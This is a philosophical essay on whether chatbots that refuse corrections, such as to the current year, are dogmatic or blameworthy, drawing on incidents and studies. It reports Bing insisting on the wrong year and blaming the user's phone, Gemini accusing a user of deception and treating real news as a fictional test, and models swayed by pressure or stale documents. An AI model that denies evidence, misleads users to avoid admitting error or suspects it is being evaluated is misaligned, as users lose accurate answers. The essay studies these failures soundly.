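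Calling someone dogmatic or closed-minded doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame. According to a review by Tanesini, Cassam defines epistemic vices as psychological qualities that ordinarily obstruct knowledge and for which someone is "blameworthy or otherwise justly criticisable". The phrase "otherwise justly criticisable" allows for vices that are nobody's fault. Similarly, Cardiff University's *What is Closed-Mindedness?* suggests that a man who can't engage with the alternatives to his view may be closed-minded even if he isn't to blame for that inability.

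### Firmness, ignorance and instructions

Refusing to reopen a question isn't always a fault. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla 2026) describes a user who told Claude Opus 4.6 that he was a scientist with new evidence that the Earth is flat, and asked if it was open to hearing more. Claude replied that the evidence for a round Earth was overwhelming. Battaly thinks closed-mindedness can even be a virtue in epistemically hostile environments, and Fantl defends a kind of dogmatism in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. Chatbots work in a fairly hostile environment, since many users try to trick them, so someone might defend the Dogmatist on these grounds.

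The defence works much better for the shape of the Earth than for the date. People can use a chatbot only after its makers have collected its training data, usually months after, so any conversation with it takes place later than everything in the data. The Dogmatist therefore had reason to doubt its date before it saw any headlines.

Ignorance of recent events is a different problem from dogmatism. In January 2026, hours after the US captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked several chatbots about it. According to its report, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude first replied that this hadn't happened as of January 2025, when its knowledge ended, then searched the web and summarised the morning's news. ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" and stuck to it. Columbia Journalism Review notes that WIRED called such mistakes "expected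 behavior" for models whose training data stop at a certain date. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT didn't know about the raid, but not why it flatly denied it, since even without a search tool it could have said that it didn't know.

A chatbot may also stick to a claim because someone instructed it to. If a museum tells its chatbot to play a ship's steward in April 1912, the chatbot is working properly when it keeps saying the year is 1912, whatever visitors show it. If a company instructs a chatbot to deny a known defect in a product, the fault lies with the company rather than the chatbot. Users rarely see these instructions, so they may not be able to tell an obedient chatbot from a dogmatic one.

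### Two chatbots that had the wrong year

In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where to see the second *Avatar* film. According to Fortune (2023), Bing answered that the film would come out on December 16, 2022, and claimed that this date was still in the future because that day was February 12, 2023. It then said it was "very confident" the year was 2022. When the user said his phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone was faulty or that he had changed its settings by accident.

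Ignorance doesn't explain this case well, because Bing had just written the correct date. It also gave the right date when asked directly, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses*. A person who behaved like this would seem to be making false claims about the calendar to avoid admitting a mistake. But a system that continues a text consistently with what it has already written might do the same with nothing to protect. We can't learn much from Bing's claim to be very confident either. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the confidence models express in words reflects their readiness to commit to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

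Google's Gemini 3 came closer to the invented Dogmatist. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it the day before its release in November 2025, it would not accept that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that it repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove the date and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. Its training data ran only through 2024, and it had no internet connection. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it accepted the date and apologised once it could search.

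Gemini's doubts also appeared when nobody was arguing with it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when Gemini was asked to edit a factual newsletter about recent events, a summary of its reasoning said that it had to treat 2025 as part of "a purely fictional scenario". The suspicion isn't absurd, because developers do test models on invented scenarios.

The Dogmatist's charge of forgery also has some logic, since the headlines must be fake if its date is right, but they can still be strong enough evidence to change its mind. Suppose it starts out 95% sure of the old year. Users paste in real headlines in half of the disputes where they are right about the date, and forged ones in 1% of the disputes where they are wrong. Out of 10,000 disputes, the old year is correct in 9,500, which produce 95 sets of forged headlines. The new year is correct in 500, which produce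 250 sets of real ones. About 72% of the sets are therefore real (250 out of 345), so a chatbot that sees headlines should conclude that the new year is probably correct. The train ticket should add a little more evidence, though less than it would alone, because someone who forged the headlines might also forge a ticket.

The Dogmatist goes wrong if it counts its confidence twice, first as its starting point and then as a reason to dismiss the evidence. If it had started out 99.9% sure, the same headlines would leave it about 95% sure, and its mistake would be its initial confidence.

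### Sticking to an answer because it is one's own

Bing's behaviour raises the possibility that models defend an answer because they have already given it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this, mainly on Google's small model Gemma 3 12B. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had agreed, disagreed or given no visible answer. Gemma then chose again, and could see its first answer in only some trials.

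Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the other model disagreed, the figures were 85% and 39.2%. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. Gemma wasn't just copying the visible answer, because it usually abandoned that answer when the researchers had secretly swapped it for the wrong one in an easy test of which of two numbers was even.

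Gemma was also too sensitive to criticism. By Bayes' rule, someone whose confidence in an answer is *p*, and who hears a source with accuracy *a* choose the only alternative, should end up with a confidence of:

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

If *p* is 80% and *a* is 70%, this comes to about 63%, so the model should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence on average about 2.6 times as much as the rule allows. In this example, that would leave it about 37% confident, and it would switch. This one small model therefore changed answers it could see too rarely, and it also gave disagreement too much weight.

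Thinking for longer doesn't reliably help. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, start from the principle that rational thinkers can't predict which way further thought will move them. If they knew that an hour's reflection would make them surer, they should be surer already. He and colleagues measured how far a model's starting belief *b* predicted the change in that belief, by fitting the equation:

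change in *b* = *M* × *b* + constant

For a rational thinker, *M* should be zero. A positive *M* means that models that initially lean towards a claim tend to move further towards it.

*M* was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which six models reasoned step by step about forecasts, contested opinions or whether to accept academic papers. It averaged about 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference overall, and the forecasts were less accurate where *M* was further from zero. These models are now old, and another model estimated their beliefs from what they wrote. But the result is a reason not to assume that a Dogmatist with time to reason would correct its mistake by reasoning.

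### Reasons and pressure

More recent models also differ in how readily they accept corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer. When the suggestion came from a user, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21% of the time. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the rates were 98% and 27%. Half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake. So even if every suggestion Opus 5 accepted from these sources was a correction, it still rejected 23 of every 50 corrections.

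Opus 5 may therefore owe some of its resistance to flattery to a general reluctance to change its answers. Instructions against flattery similarly made models less willing to accept reliable sources as well as users' opinions. Still, models followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. They were also especially likely to accept the result of a lookup tool, which may help explain why Gemini accepted a search result when it hadn't accepted Karpathy's word. But most of them gave nearly as much weight to a user's report of such a result.

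A chatbot can also be too easy to correct. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated documents can make models abandon correct answers. For example, a chatbot that accepted any headline a user pasted in as current would get the date wrong whenever the headline came from an old newspaper.

In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) wrote 36 scenarios to separate the effect of reasons from that of pressure, using questions such as whether a patient should receive antibiotics. They added a relevant fact to some versions. In others, a person such as a manager or customer pushed for the same conclusion without adding any facts. They scored the effect from −1 to 1, with a positive score meaning that answers moved towards the favoured conclusion more often than away from it.

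Guo and Cui's scores for the small model Qwen3-8B were 0.35 for facts and 0.12 for pressure when it had to say whether it supported a claim, but −0.04 for facts and 0.18 for pressure when it had to recommend an action. Whether the model responded to reasons therefore depended on what they asked it for. Instructions to resist pressure made another small model, Gemma3-12B, change its probability estimates more under pressure than before, but partly in the direction opposite to the pressure. People can still steer a chatbot that responds to pressure by doing the reverse of what they want.

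### Whether a chatbot has a dogmatic character

One stubborn conversation doesn't show that a chatbot has a dogmatic character. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models rate moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed them an argument for a different rating. When that rating was two points away, Qwen-3.7-Max shifted a lot, and the suggested rating gained 80% as much probability as the model's original rating lost. But on a set of simple factual questions, opposing arguments didn't move it towards the wrong answer at all. This difference may be reasonable, since people should also hold their views on hard dilemmas less firmly than their knowledge of plain facts.

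The chatbots' behaviour in Sokol and colleagues' study is harder to defend. The researchers tested eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five false claims, including that the Earth is flat and that 2 + 2 = 5. Over 20 turns, they offered no evidence for the claims, only appeals to friendship and general scepticism about whether a model can know anything. Every older model eventually accepted, or suspended judgement about, a claim it had earlier rejected. Some accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user said that friends should trust each other. The newer models held out longer and often saw through the emotional appeals, but none held firm throughout.

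According to Sokol and colleagues, the models kept a view while they had a reply to the latest objection and gave it up when they ran out of replies. People usually go on believing that 2 + 2 = 4 even if they can't refute a sceptic, and they aren't dogmatic for doing so. However, the researchers didn't put people through the same conversations, and they recorded whether a model gave way in any of five attempts, not how often.

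A chatbot's manner can also be misleading. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* quotes a chatbot that told a doubting user, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error." The chatbot had already said 1989, so although it apologised like the Flatterer, it kept its answer, as the Dogmatist does.

Human dogmatists are inconsistent too. A man may refuse to change his mind about politics but be open to any suggestion about cooking, and his friends can still blame him for being dogmatic about politics. But his stubbornness usually depends on whether he cares about the subject, whereas a chatbot's may depend on whether it can see its last answer, or on whether the user asked for an opinion or a recommendation.

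However, Gemma seems to have had a lasting tendency to cling to its own answers and overreact to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues built a statistical model of how Gemma changed its mind on general knowledge questions, and the model also predicted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics problems quite well. This tendency is a character trait of a sort, but "dogmatic" describes only the clinging, not the overreaction. In any case, blame doesn't have to be for a character trait, because someone could blame the Dogmatist just for how it treated the headlines in one conversation.

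### Refusing a correction and being unable to take one in

Suppose a man insists that it is still last year and calls his neighbour's newspaper a fake. He can be blamed even though criticism has no effect on him, because he knows what newspapers are, would trust this one about football, and could buy another to check the date. His neighbour blames him for resisting criticism, so it would be odd if resisting it more strongly excused him.

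Now suppose that a brain injury has left the man unable to form new memories. He reads the newspaper, agrees that he had the year wrong, and gives the old year again ten minutes later. Nobody should blame him. In Battaly's terms, he is unable to retain the evidence, whereas the stubborn man is unwilling to engage with it. Chatbots that keep no notes are like the injured man in that they forget between conversations. But forgetting doesn't excuse the Dogmatist, because it rejects the headlines while they are still in the conversation.

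To find out whether the chatbot could have accepted the headlines, a tester could show it the same ones in a new conversation, before it has given any date, or tell it that the wrong date came from a different chatbot. If it then accepted the headlines, it was able to understand them as evidence, and its own earlier answer had kept it from accepting them. If it rejected them every time, it would look more like a system that can't take in the correction at all. It would then be closed-minded in Battaly's broad sense, but calling it dogmatic would wrongly suggest that it was unwilling to accept the correction.

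Passing this test wouldn't prove that the Dogmatist could have done better in the original conversation, where its earlier answers were part of the text it was continuing. Angry people can't always listen either, but they can go for a walk and think again, and we blame them partly because they didn't. A chatbot with time to reason has a similar chance to reconsider, if the reasoning doesn't just entrench its first answer.

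### What the positions imply about the Dogmatist

Brown's account fits a chatbot like Gemini better than one like Bing. Gemini seems to have treated the old year as true both in an argument and while quietly editing a newsletter, which is fairly good evidence of a belief, at least on a dispositional theory. Bing wrote two incompatible years within a few lines, so it is harder to say which one it believed. Brown would also require that the chatbot could have avoided the mistake. Gemini changed its answer after a search, which is some evidence that it could have.

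McHugh's theory would exempt a Dogmatist that no evidence could move, but Gemini did change its mind, so that exemption doesn't apply. Gemini also behaved as an answerable believer should on Hieronymi's theory. Karpathy could ask why it thought he was lying, and it withdrew the accusation when its reasons turned out to be wrong.

On Boult's account, the Dogmatist is an apt target of epistemic blame only if it can care whether its answers are justified. Defending an answer because it is one's own shows at most a concern for consistency. The argument from quality of will has the same weakness, because a user's resentment at being accused of forgery would be fitting only if the accusation reflected a real attitude towards the user.

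Without settling these questions, Heil could recommend that users look up the date elsewhere, turn on the search tool, or start a new conversation instead of arguing in the old one. Altehenger and Menges could see more point in a public complaint, which might reach the chatbot's makers, than in a private reproach. Sceptics about epistemic blame could note that the date is wrong without going on to blame the chatbot.

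This is one of the easier cases for those who blame people and companies. Developers know that the latest date in the training data will have passed by the time anyone uses the model, and they can include the current date in the instructions it receives with every conversation. If they didn't, they were careless about an easily foreseeable problem, whether or not the chatbot was also at fault for rejecting the headlines.
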